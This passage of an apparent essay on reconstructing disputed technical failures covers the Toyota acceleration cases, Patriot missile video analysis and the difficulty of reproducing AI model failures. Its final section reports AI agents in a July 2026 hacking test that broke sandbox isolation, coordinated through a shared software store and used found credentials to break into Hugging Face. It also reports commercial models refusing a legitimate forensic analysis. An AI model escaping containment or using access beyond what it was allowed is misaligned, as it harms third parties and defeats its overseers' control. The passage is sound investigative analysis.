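Toyota also attacked Gilbert's funding. WardsAuto's *Toyota Refutes Test Results* reports that Toyota said the money came from Sean Kane, whom it called an advocate for lawyers suing the company. Kane's firm, Safety Research & Strategies, defended Gilbert in *Response to Toyota and Exponent Regarding Dr. David Gilbert’s preliminary report*, but conceded that more research was needed to connect the fault he demonstrated with the drivers' complaints. Gilbert had shown that the computer could accept a false signal as real, but not that anything in an ordinary car would produce that signal.

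The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's lead engineer said in February 2011 that NASA "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations" (statement reproduced in The Auto Channel, 2012). But NASA did find tin whiskers, hair-like crystals that grow from tin and can cause short circuits, in some pedal sensors. It also found ways for the throttle to open somewhat against the driver's command without setting a fault code. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) took this as proof that Toyota's main defence was false.

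When a senator asked about tin whiskers, NHTSA's head, David Strickland, replied that it would take several short circuits to open the throttle wide, and that the agencies had not found this happening in real cars. CALCE, an electronics laboratory at the University of Maryland, still considered pure tin an unnecessary risk in any electronic part.

Toyota overstated NASA's result. In 2012 Toyota's *‘Tin Whiskers’ and Other Discredited Unintended Acceleration Theories* stated that the government's investigations had found "no real-world scenarios" in which Toyota's electronics could cause unintended acceleration. NASA had reported only that it found no evidence of such a scenario, and had warned that this did not prove one could not occur. Toyota treated the failure to find a fault as proof that there was none, much as AECL had done when its engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54.

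### The Bookout trial

In September 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped down a motorway exit ramp in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs' expert was Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into machines who had spent many months studying Toyota's source code under guard.

Barr testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the engine computer's concurrent tasks. This task set the throttle angle and ran several of the safety checks, so its failure could leave the throttle open with nothing to close it. A separate monitor was supposed to restart the computer after a serious fault, but it could miss the loss of this task. NASA had believed the memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, but Barr said the Camry's main processor had no such protection. Engineers had deliberately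 stopped the task in real Camrys and observed the loss of throttle control.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Barr's case was much stronger than Gilbert's because it was based on the car's actual program and required no rewiring. But someone still had to trigger the fault in the tests, and Barr had no record of the task stopping in Bookout's car, though such a fault would leave no trace after the engine was switched off.

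Proving that a fault is possible does not show how likely it is to have caused a particular crash. An investigator has to compare it with the alternatives, here mainly the possibility that the driver pressed the wrong pedal:

odds of a fault against a pedal error = (frequency of the fault ÷ frequency of the error) × (probability of the evidence if there was a fault ÷ its probability if there was an error)

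Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers confuse the pedals 100 times as often as the software fails. With no other evidence, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a pedal error. If the skid marks are 50 times as likely after a software fault, the odds fall to 2 to 1, still in favour of a pedal error. If they are 200 times as likely, a software fault becomes twice as likely as a pedal error. Gilbert and Barr showed that the frequency of a fault was above zero, but did not establish how high it was.

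Toyota's best evidence came from the data recorders of dozens of crashed Toyotas. NHTSA read them and found that in most cases the driver had not braked, which fits a pedal error. The National Academies reviewed NHTSA's work and, by Toyota's account, found that the agency was justified in closing its investigation. The critics' best answer is that the recorder depended on the car's own electronics and might have stored a false signal, and that software faults leave no physical trace. Bookout's car had also left long skid marks, which her lawyers said showed her trying to stop.

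A civil jury only has to find that a cause is more likely than not, so the verdict for Bookout does not contradict NASA's finding no proof. The verdict is also weak evidence of what caused other drivers' crashes. In 2014 Toyota admitted misleading the public about sticking and trapped pedals and paid $1.2 billion. This gave people good reason to distrust the company, but both defects were mechanical.

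### Patriot missiles on television

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to shoot them down with Patriot missiles. A Patriot explodes when its fuse senses a target nearby and destroys itself if it finds none, so it makes a fireball whether it succeeds or fails. On television, these fireballs seemed to confirm official statements that almost every Patriot attack succeeded.

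*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reports that the Army put Patriot's success rate at 96 percent in March 1991, 69 percent in May, and 59 percent in April 1992. The paper was written by members of a panel that the American Physical Society had appointed to examine the dispute. Patriot crews had mostly run their equipment without data recorders, for fear that recorders would cause malfunctions, so the Army had to rely on scattered printouts and inspections of craters.

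The inspections were poor. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* describes how one engineer covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, arriving days or weeks later, when troops had often filled in the craters. The report based on these inspections counted a Scud warhead as destroyed unless someone had found damage on the ground, even though some units had not looked for any. The Patriot's computer was also unreliable, because it could record a probable kill when the missile had exploded at up to six times the maximum effective distance.

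*Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, checked the Army's evidence. It found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 percent of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. The auditors concluded that nobody had the data to say how well the Patriot had performed. The actual success rate could be well above 9 percent, because that figure counts only the engagements with strong evidence of success.

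Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied television recordings covering more than half of the Patriot missile engagements in the 1991 Gulf War. They found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead (Lewis and Postol, 1993, *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*).

### What 30 frames a second can show

The strongest-sounding objection to this evidence was that the cameras were too slow. They recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud at a typical interception height moved about 70 metres between frames. The Patriot's fireball stayed almost still, but the Scud could move up to 70 metres between the explosion and the first frame that showed the fireball. The physicist Peter Zimmerman told Congress that a successful interception would therefore look like a miss, with the Patriot exploding behind its target.

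He was right about this, but Lewis and Postol had allowed for it. They measured the gap between the Scud and the centre of the fireball in that first frame, and divided it by the distance the Scud moved from one frame to the next. If the result is *N*, and the Patriot exploded near the Scud's line of flight, then at the moment of the explosion:

actual gap ≥ (*N* − 1) × distance the Scud travels per frame

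Subtracting 1 allows for the largest possible error from the frame rate. The camera's angle shortens both measured distances by about the same factor, so it hardly affects *N*. A Patriot that exploded well away from the line of flight would have missed anyway.

Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was about 3 or more. At 70 metres per frame, this puts the Patriot at least 140 metres from the Scud. To be effective, it had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres. In one attempt over Riyadh, *N* was about 9, so the gap was at least 560 metres. Of 32 attempts that Sullivan and colleagues list from the MIT analysis, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, and Lewis and Postol needed other evidence to judge the result.

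GAO's auditors rejected the film altogether. *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) cites experts who said that 30 frames a second was too slow, since the test range's cameras recorded 120 to 250, and that one camera could not establish a miss distance. But the auditors had not done their own technical review of the videos. The experts were right that the film could not give an exact distance, but it could still show that a distance was too large for the Patriot to have worked, just as Steven Wereley's rough measurement of the Deepwater Horizon leak was enough to rule out 5,000 barrels a day.

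### How many Patriots failed?

Sullivan and colleagues compared the two sides' totals. The Army's 59 percent success rate implied 26 successes and 18 failures in 44 engagements. Lewis and Postol counted at least 26 failures in the filmed engagements, so the two totals could not both be right even if every unfilmed Patriot engagement had succeeded.

The best defence of the Army's figures came from Zimmerman and two engineers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, sorted the 29 engagements that Lewis and Postol had judged by the best evidence of failure in each:

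| Best evidence of failure | Engagements | Reply by Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 | accepted as failures |
| Every filmed attempt was a clear miss | 4 | the missiles' angles could make a hit look like a miss |
| Object left the fireball on the same path | 3 | a disabled warhead could do the same |
| Flash on the ground | 12 | a falling object can flash without exploding |
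| Other | 2 | no sound basis for calling these failures |

Critics of the reconstruction objected that a Patriot could hardly pass all its tests unless it made the Scud disintegrate. This objection is serious because tests that a successful intercept could not pass cannot show that an intercept failed. The critics also said that the Army had recovered debris with Patriot damage from two of the four engagements classed as clear misses. Outsiders could not check this properly because the Army kept its scores for individual engagements secret.

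Most of the disagreement was about the flashes. Zimmerman had shown that a test missile with no explosive could produce a similar flash on impact. Sullivan and colleagues found the MIT interpretation more convincing. Six of the 18 flashes on film coincided with extensive damage, including the one from the Scud that destroyed an American barracks in Dhahran. A Scud that the Army recovered unexploded had produced no visible flash, although the camera may have lost it just before it landed.

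Where Lewis and Postol measured the speed of the falling objects, it was consistent with a warhead that had separated from the missile. By Sullivan and colleagues' figures, such a warhead would hit the ground with only about a fifteenth of the energy in its explosive, so a large flash from impact alone is less likely. But they assumed that nearly every warhead that reached the ground had exploded, because the Army reported only four duds in the war. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army had counted only duds intact enough to identify.

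The film makes the Army's 59 percent figure very hard to believe. Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff both later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over their country. It is much harder to show that the Patriot never destroyed a warhead, because some recovered Scuds had fragments in them. Sullivan and colleagues checked the MIT method but did not remeasure the tapes, and one of them doubted that the bright object was always the warhead. They proposed a study combining the film with the Army's secret data, but the Defense Department declined in 1994.

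### The experimenter's regress

*The Golem at Large*, by the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, uses the Patriot dispute to illustrate a more general problem, which Collins calls the *experimenter's regress*. People cannot be sure that a test was done properly until they know the correct result, but they ran the test to find that result. Collins's best-known example is Joseph Weber, a physicist who reported detecting gravitational waves around 1970. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. A good detector would have found nothing only if there were no waves to detect, and that was what the physicists were trying to find out.

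Collins and Pinch add the idea of *evidential context*: the same result can count for or against a technology, depending on the question. A Patriot exploding near a Scud is a success if the question is whether the fuse worked, but may be a failure if the question is whether the Scud's warhead survived. They argue that official estimates of the Patriot's success fell partly because investigators began to ask how many kills they could be confident of, rather than how many there were. They conclude that it remains unclear whether the Patriot shot down any Scuds.

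Several philosophers and historians think Collins overstates the problem. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that gravitational-wave detection was an unusual experiment. Physicists can usually calibrate an instrument with a substitute signal of known size, so they don't have to judge it by the disputed result. Collins himself had studied scientists copying a new laser, and found "never any doubt" about when one was working.

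Weber's critics also had reasons to doubt his claim whether or not the waves existed. He had reported matching signals from two detectors, but the recordings turned out to have been made four hours apart. According to the science magazine Nautilus, physicists had agreed by 1975 that his claim was unsupported, although Weber never accepted this.

Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that Collins rediscovered an ancient sceptical puzzle, in which every standard of truth needs another standard to justify it. They take their answer from the "mitigated" sceptics, who gave up on certainty but thought people could still reach reasonable agreement through argument. Brown (2008), in *Inquiry, Evidence, and Experiment*, attributes the regress to an overly abstract idea of evidence, in which evidence only ever supports a theory in one direction.

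The Patriot dispute partly supports both sides. The flash from the Dhahran barracks was a calibration of the kind Franklin describes, because everyone knew this warhead had exploded. The frame-rate problem also had a mathematical answer that did not depend on how well the Patriot worked. But nobody had film of a warhead that a Patriot was known to have destroyed, so nobody could check whether the MIT method would have recognised a success. The regress is a danger when a test has no cases with known answers. Attempts to judge an AI model's motives face the same difficulty.

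### Why famous cases give no success rate

The Therac-25, the Pentium and Volkswagen's diesels are famous largely because the outsiders were right. When someone wrongly blames a machine, the maker usually sends a polite letter and the matter ends there. Collins and Pinch make a related point about their own examples, saying that disputed cases are an unrepresentative sample because most technology is never disputed.

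Famous cases can make outsiders seem right more often than they are. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 challenges to official accounts, and 10 are correct. If all 10 become famous, along with five of the 990 mistaken ones, then two-thirds of the famous challenges are correct, compared with 1 percent of all challenges.

Some correct challenges are also missing from the public record. A company may settle with a victim in secret, or an outsider may never get the evidence that would have proved them right. NBC's mistake became famous because GM could spend about $2 million exposing it, which few targets of a false accusation could afford. Without a record of every challenge, including those that failed or lapsed, nobody can say how often outsiders are right. The documented cases can show which methods worked and how others went wrong, but a maker's past errors don't reliably indicate whether its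 latest critic is correct.

### Criteria for a sound reconstruction

These criteria apply equally to a maker's rebuttal. The Army's count of destroyed warheads would have failed several of them.

1. The investigators disclose everything they did to the product, including changes they think made no difference. NBC's igniters would have been far less damaging if it had told its viewers about them.
2. They list the conditions of the original failure and say which ones they matched, which they changed and which they do not know.
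3. They use controls. Running the same test on a comparable product, as Toyota did with other makes of car, shows whether the result is peculiar to the one under suspicion.
4. They try the method on cases with known answers, including at least one where the official account is right. A method that would report a failure every time is useless.
5. They work out the largest error the method could produce and draw only conclusions that would survive it. This is why Lewis and Postol could use slow film to identify large misses but not small ones.
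6. To claim that a fault caused a particular event, they find some trace of it in that event, such as a log entry, a damaged part or a witness's account, and compare it with the other possible causes. Without such a trace, they claim only that the fault was possible.
7. They release enough data for an opponent to repeat the work, and someone with no stake in the result does so. Sullivan and colleagues concluded from the Patriot dispute that a weapon's manufacturer and the office that bought it should never be the only ones to judge how it performed.

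## Reproducing an AI system's failure

Fritz Hager could reproduce the Therac-25's fault because the machine that had injured his patients was still in his hospital. People mostly use language models over the internet, through an app or an *API* (a connection that lets other programs send the model requests), so the version they reach may no longer be the one that failed. To reproduce a failure, an outsider has to work out what the system consisted of when it failed, then run it enough times to account for random variation in its output.

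### What counts as the same system

The model snapshot is the most obvious thing to match. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together listed the switch in a public changelog, but a customer who missed it and used the old name to repeat a failure from early January would have tested the wrong model.

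A failure can also come from the software around an unchanged model. In early 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium.
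- On 26 March it tried to make idle sessions cheaper to resume by deleting their old reasoning once, after an hour without use. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had chosen its course.
- On 16 April it added a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation, telling the model to keep most final responses under 100 words. In one later evaluation, performance fell by 3 percent.

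The API was unaffected, so someone who sent the same request through it would have missed all three problems. Someone who opened a new session in Claude Code would have missed the deleted reasoning, and a user who had manually set the effort to high would have missed the first change.

Reproducing a failure can also depend on having the tools the system used. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that when users asked its chatbot Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Without the search tool, Grok could not have found the meme. Even with the tool, a later test would search a changed web that included news reports about the failure.

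Many companies screen requests with safety filters, which may block a request or send it to another model. A user whose request was rerouted may be investigating a failure by a model they did not know they were using.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Even if an outsider matches all of this, the same request may produce a different answer. Part of the variation is deliberate. For each possible next token *i*, the model computes a score *z*. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random:

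probability of token *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ sum of e^(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*

*T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73 percent probability at a temperature of 1 and an 88 percent probability at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks the token with the highest score.

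A temperature of zero should therefore remove the randomness, but in practice the scores themselves vary. For two weeks in August 2025, researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

Because computers round numbers, the order of a calculation can change its result. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would calculate 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Models add up huge quantities of numbers, so a different order can slightly change a score.

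In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the article argues that the order varies mainly because the load on the server changes. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch size affects how the computer carries out the calculation. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had thought the order varied because parallel parts of a chip finished at unpredictable times.

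If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Code released by He's team gives the same result whatever the batch size, but only the model's operator can install it. An outsider using an API cannot recreate the load at the time of the incident, and so can normally reproduce only the failure rate, not the original event.

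### How many runs are enough

If a failure has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Number of runs | Failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

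An AI system that fails on 1 in 10,000 requests would almost certainly not fail in 100 test runs, but it would fail about 100 times a day in a service that answers a million requests a day.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test produces no failures. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, 3,000 runs would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure. A tester who sees none in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. More generally, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

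This limit holds only for the conditions tested. Three thousand fresh Claude Code sessions would not have revealed a bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour. The limit also assumes that the system didn't change between runs, which an outsider using an API can't guarantee. Repeating an agent's run thousands of times can also be much more expensive than repeating a short chatbot question, because each run can last for millions of tokens. That is one reason to restart an agent partway through a transcript instead of running it from the beginning.

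### Detecting a changed or substituted model

Researchers have developed tests that compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones to detect whether the provider has changed it. Other tests compare the model's answers with those of a trusted copy to check whether the provider is serving the model it advertises.

An outsider who reproduces a failure through an unofficial service might blame a company whose model never received the request, because the service may have substituted another model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (a particular model as offered by a particular service) from three of the services, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions,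 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs. The researchers caution that a match with another model's "fingerprint" supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it.

Even a legitimate service can differ from the model its developer released. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared Meta's released Llama weights with 31 commercial endpoints serving those models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave a measurably different range of answers. Providers may fine-tune a model or compress it to save money, or they may just choose another temperature or system prompt. A good test for whether a provider has substituted a different model has to allow for these ordinary choices.

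*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one way of doing so. The tester runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The test adds up the surprise of every token in an answer, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The tester first finds the temperature that brings the *z* scores as close to zero as possible, since an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together. Answers from a different model should still stand out, so the tester counts those with *z* above 3 and compares that count with what honest settings would produce.

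The researchers tried the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9 percent of the time. They also simulated a provider that secretly sent a tenth of its requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test caught this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, never caught it in the settings where the researchers compared the two tests.

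The new test had a serious gap, though. It never detected an older version of the advertised Qwen model, served by Qwen's developer, when that version wrote a tenth of the normal-length answers. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude.

Outsiders can detect a change in a model without access to its weights. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the first token of each answer at 189 endpoints, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about some of them, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned these probabilities.

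The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes to a model from the text of its answers alone. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied, so that at zero temperature the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. The random variation that makes failures hard to reproduce helps reveal these ties. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break them. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together's replacement of the Mistral model.

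These methods show that something changed, but not what. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert from a similar monitor in December 2025. The provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The monitor could also be slow, taking 18 hourly checks to detect that the researchers had lowered a model's temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

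Will Cai and colleagues warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a dishonest provider might also cheat by recognising test questions and answering only those with the proper model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test. For someone investigating a past incident, the biggest obstacle is that a test for change needs measurements from before the change, which nobody can collect afterwards.

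### Who answered as Claude Fable 5?

In 2026 professional testers had trouble even when the company openly sent requests to a second model. Anthropic put classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, in front of Claude Fable 5 to screen for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions in Anthropic's own apps, and that API users got a refusal unless they had chosen to let Opus 4.8 try.

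Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35 percent of the tasks, and the switch sometimes came partway through one. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, compared with a pass rate of 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over.

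A model's score could depend heavily on how testers counted refusals. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56 percent and moved the model from second place to 94th. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the two models together and the second measures Fable 5 alone. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because its questions were secret and Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

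Anyone investigating a harmful answer from "Fable 5" would also have difficulty reproducing it. The answer might have come from Opus 4.8 in the app, while an outsider who repeated the question through the API might get only a refusal. Anthropic could also adjust the classifiers at any time, so the same question might reach a different model a week later.

### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying $22.50 for an account and asking Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok's visible reasoning showed it searching the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel".

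Willison had reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. That would be unlikely if it happened in fewer than 5 percent of runs, so it was probably not rare for that question. But another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements instead and answer "Palestine". The handful of published attempts can't establish a rate, because people who saw nothing unusual had less reason to post.

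When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides instead of the one-word answer he had requested. The Decoder reported that users had also seen Grok search for Musk's opinions on abortion and immigration.

Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and found no instruction from xAI to follow its owner. He guessed that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, reasoned that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked for Musk's views. This was not conclusive, because Grok may not have repeated its instructions accurately, and the prompt would not show anything the model had learned in training.

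Four days later xAI confirmed both the behaviour and the substance of Willison's explanation. It published a change to the system prompt that told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Outsiders had explained the behaviour before the company did, so they had no official account to contradict. The agreement between xAI and Willison is stronger evidence that Grok ran the searches than of why it ran them, since both explanations may rest on the model's written reasoning.

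### Two disputes over Claude's quality

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse or less consistent. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reports that the problem looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic acknowledged in *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, that one bug had degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 answers for a month and another had affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 answers for about ten days. The company described three bugs in its final postmortem. At the worst point, the problems affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4.

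Anthropic confirmed the users' complaint, identified the causes, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. In the postmortem, which Willison (2025) quotes, it also denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. The users' measurements did not contradict this denial, but users could not verify it, because a bug and a deliberate cut in quality could look the same from outside.

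The 2026 dispute over Claude Code produced better outside evidence because the program saves logs on the user's own computer. By mid-April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) had reported complaints about Claude's performance. One user had published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis of 6,852 session logs from four software projects. In these logs, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2 between 8 and 23 March. The proportion of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6 percent to 34 percent.

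The analysis attributed the failure to a reduction in Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic had begun to hide from the logs in March. The hidden text still carried a coded signature, and in earlier logs the signature's length had closely matched the length of the reasoning. From this relationship, benvanik estimated that the reasoning had already shrunk by about two-thirds in late February.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He suggested that Claude, which had written the analysis for benvanik, might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This did not explain the drop in February, before the hiding began. Cherny attributed that drop to two deliberate changes. On 9 February Anthropic had started letting the new Opus 4.6 model decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

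The logs show a real change in how Claude worked for this user, but they cannot separate the effect of Anthropic's changes from that of different tasks. The user's requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, partly because benvanik was running more sessions on more projects, so the work was no longer comparable. Files read per edit had also fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 in one week around the start of February, before any of the changes that Cherny or Anthropic mentioned.

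In its April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse and accepted that lowering the default effort had been a mistake. It also identified two causes that benvanik had not: the repeated deletion of reasoning and the limit on response length. But the earliest change it listed dates from 4 March, so the postmortem does not explain the decline in the February logs. The official account is therefore incomplete on this point, though the outside evidence does not prove any of it false.

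In another reply, Cherny suggested a possible cause that the postmortem does not mention. After reading five transcripts from users, he wrote that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, even though the effort setting was high. He suspected the system that lets the model decide how long to reason.

Like AECL's engineers, Anthropic's had the system but had trouble reproducing the conditions under which it failed. Anthropic's staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and the company's evaluations initially did not detect the failures. Even when engineers tested the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

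### Open weights and preserved snapshots

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and rerun it years later. They can choose every setting, install software that removes the effects of batch size, and repeat a test 30,000 times without asking the developer. But they have to run the copy themselves, because a hosted version of the model may change. Of the 37 suspected changes in Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study, 34 involved open-weight models.

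For closed models, outsiders depend on the company to keep old snapshots available, which it can do for a while under a dated name. The same study monitored OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change. But a company can withdraw a snapshot before anyone investigates, as OpenAI had done with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Companies could instead keep retired models in secure storage and restore them for investigations, without still offering them to the public.

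The weights alone would often not be enough to reproduce a failure. The Claude Code problems of 2026 came from settings and software around the models, so an investigator could have run exact copies of the weights and found nothing wrong. A useful archive would also include the system prompt, the tools, the safety filters and the software that ran the model, with the dates of each change. It would need a record of which model answered each request, so that investigators could tell whether to restore Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

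Outsiders would still have to trust that the restored model was the original. Cryptographers have designed ways to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, and faster methods still need the provider's cooperation. An easier check would be to compare the restored model with measurements that outsiders made before the incident. A close match would be good evidence that it was the same model, but a mismatch could just mean that the company was now running it on different hardware.

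## Reading the transcripts: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then locked away the research model behind most of the attack, so investigators had to rely on the records it left behind. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research whom OpenAI admitted to its premises reconstructed what had happened. The researchers corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive, but they could be confident in the correction only after a test of their data showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had left out most of the attack.

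### The attack

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

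On 7 July OpenAI began a new round of tests with tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, and on 8 July some of them began using it as a message board. They also found a way to reach the internet through the store. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public web and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, as OpenAI reported in August, agents ran their own commands in 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system and copied four private code repositories.

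### What each company could see

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

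A fuller reconstruction followed at the end of July, in a 23-page report that Fortune (2026) described as the story of the first significant autonomous AI hack. skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the report's count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, roughly two and a half of which the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems. The company had recovered these actions from logs on a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs, so it was not relying only on its own servers. The logs recorded what the attacker had done, but OpenAI held the transcripts that contained the reasoning behind it.

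When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet know that it had anything to explain. It wrote as an ordinary customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again. They asked the company to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

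Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own records. The two companies collected their records separately, before either knew of the connection, so the match is strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

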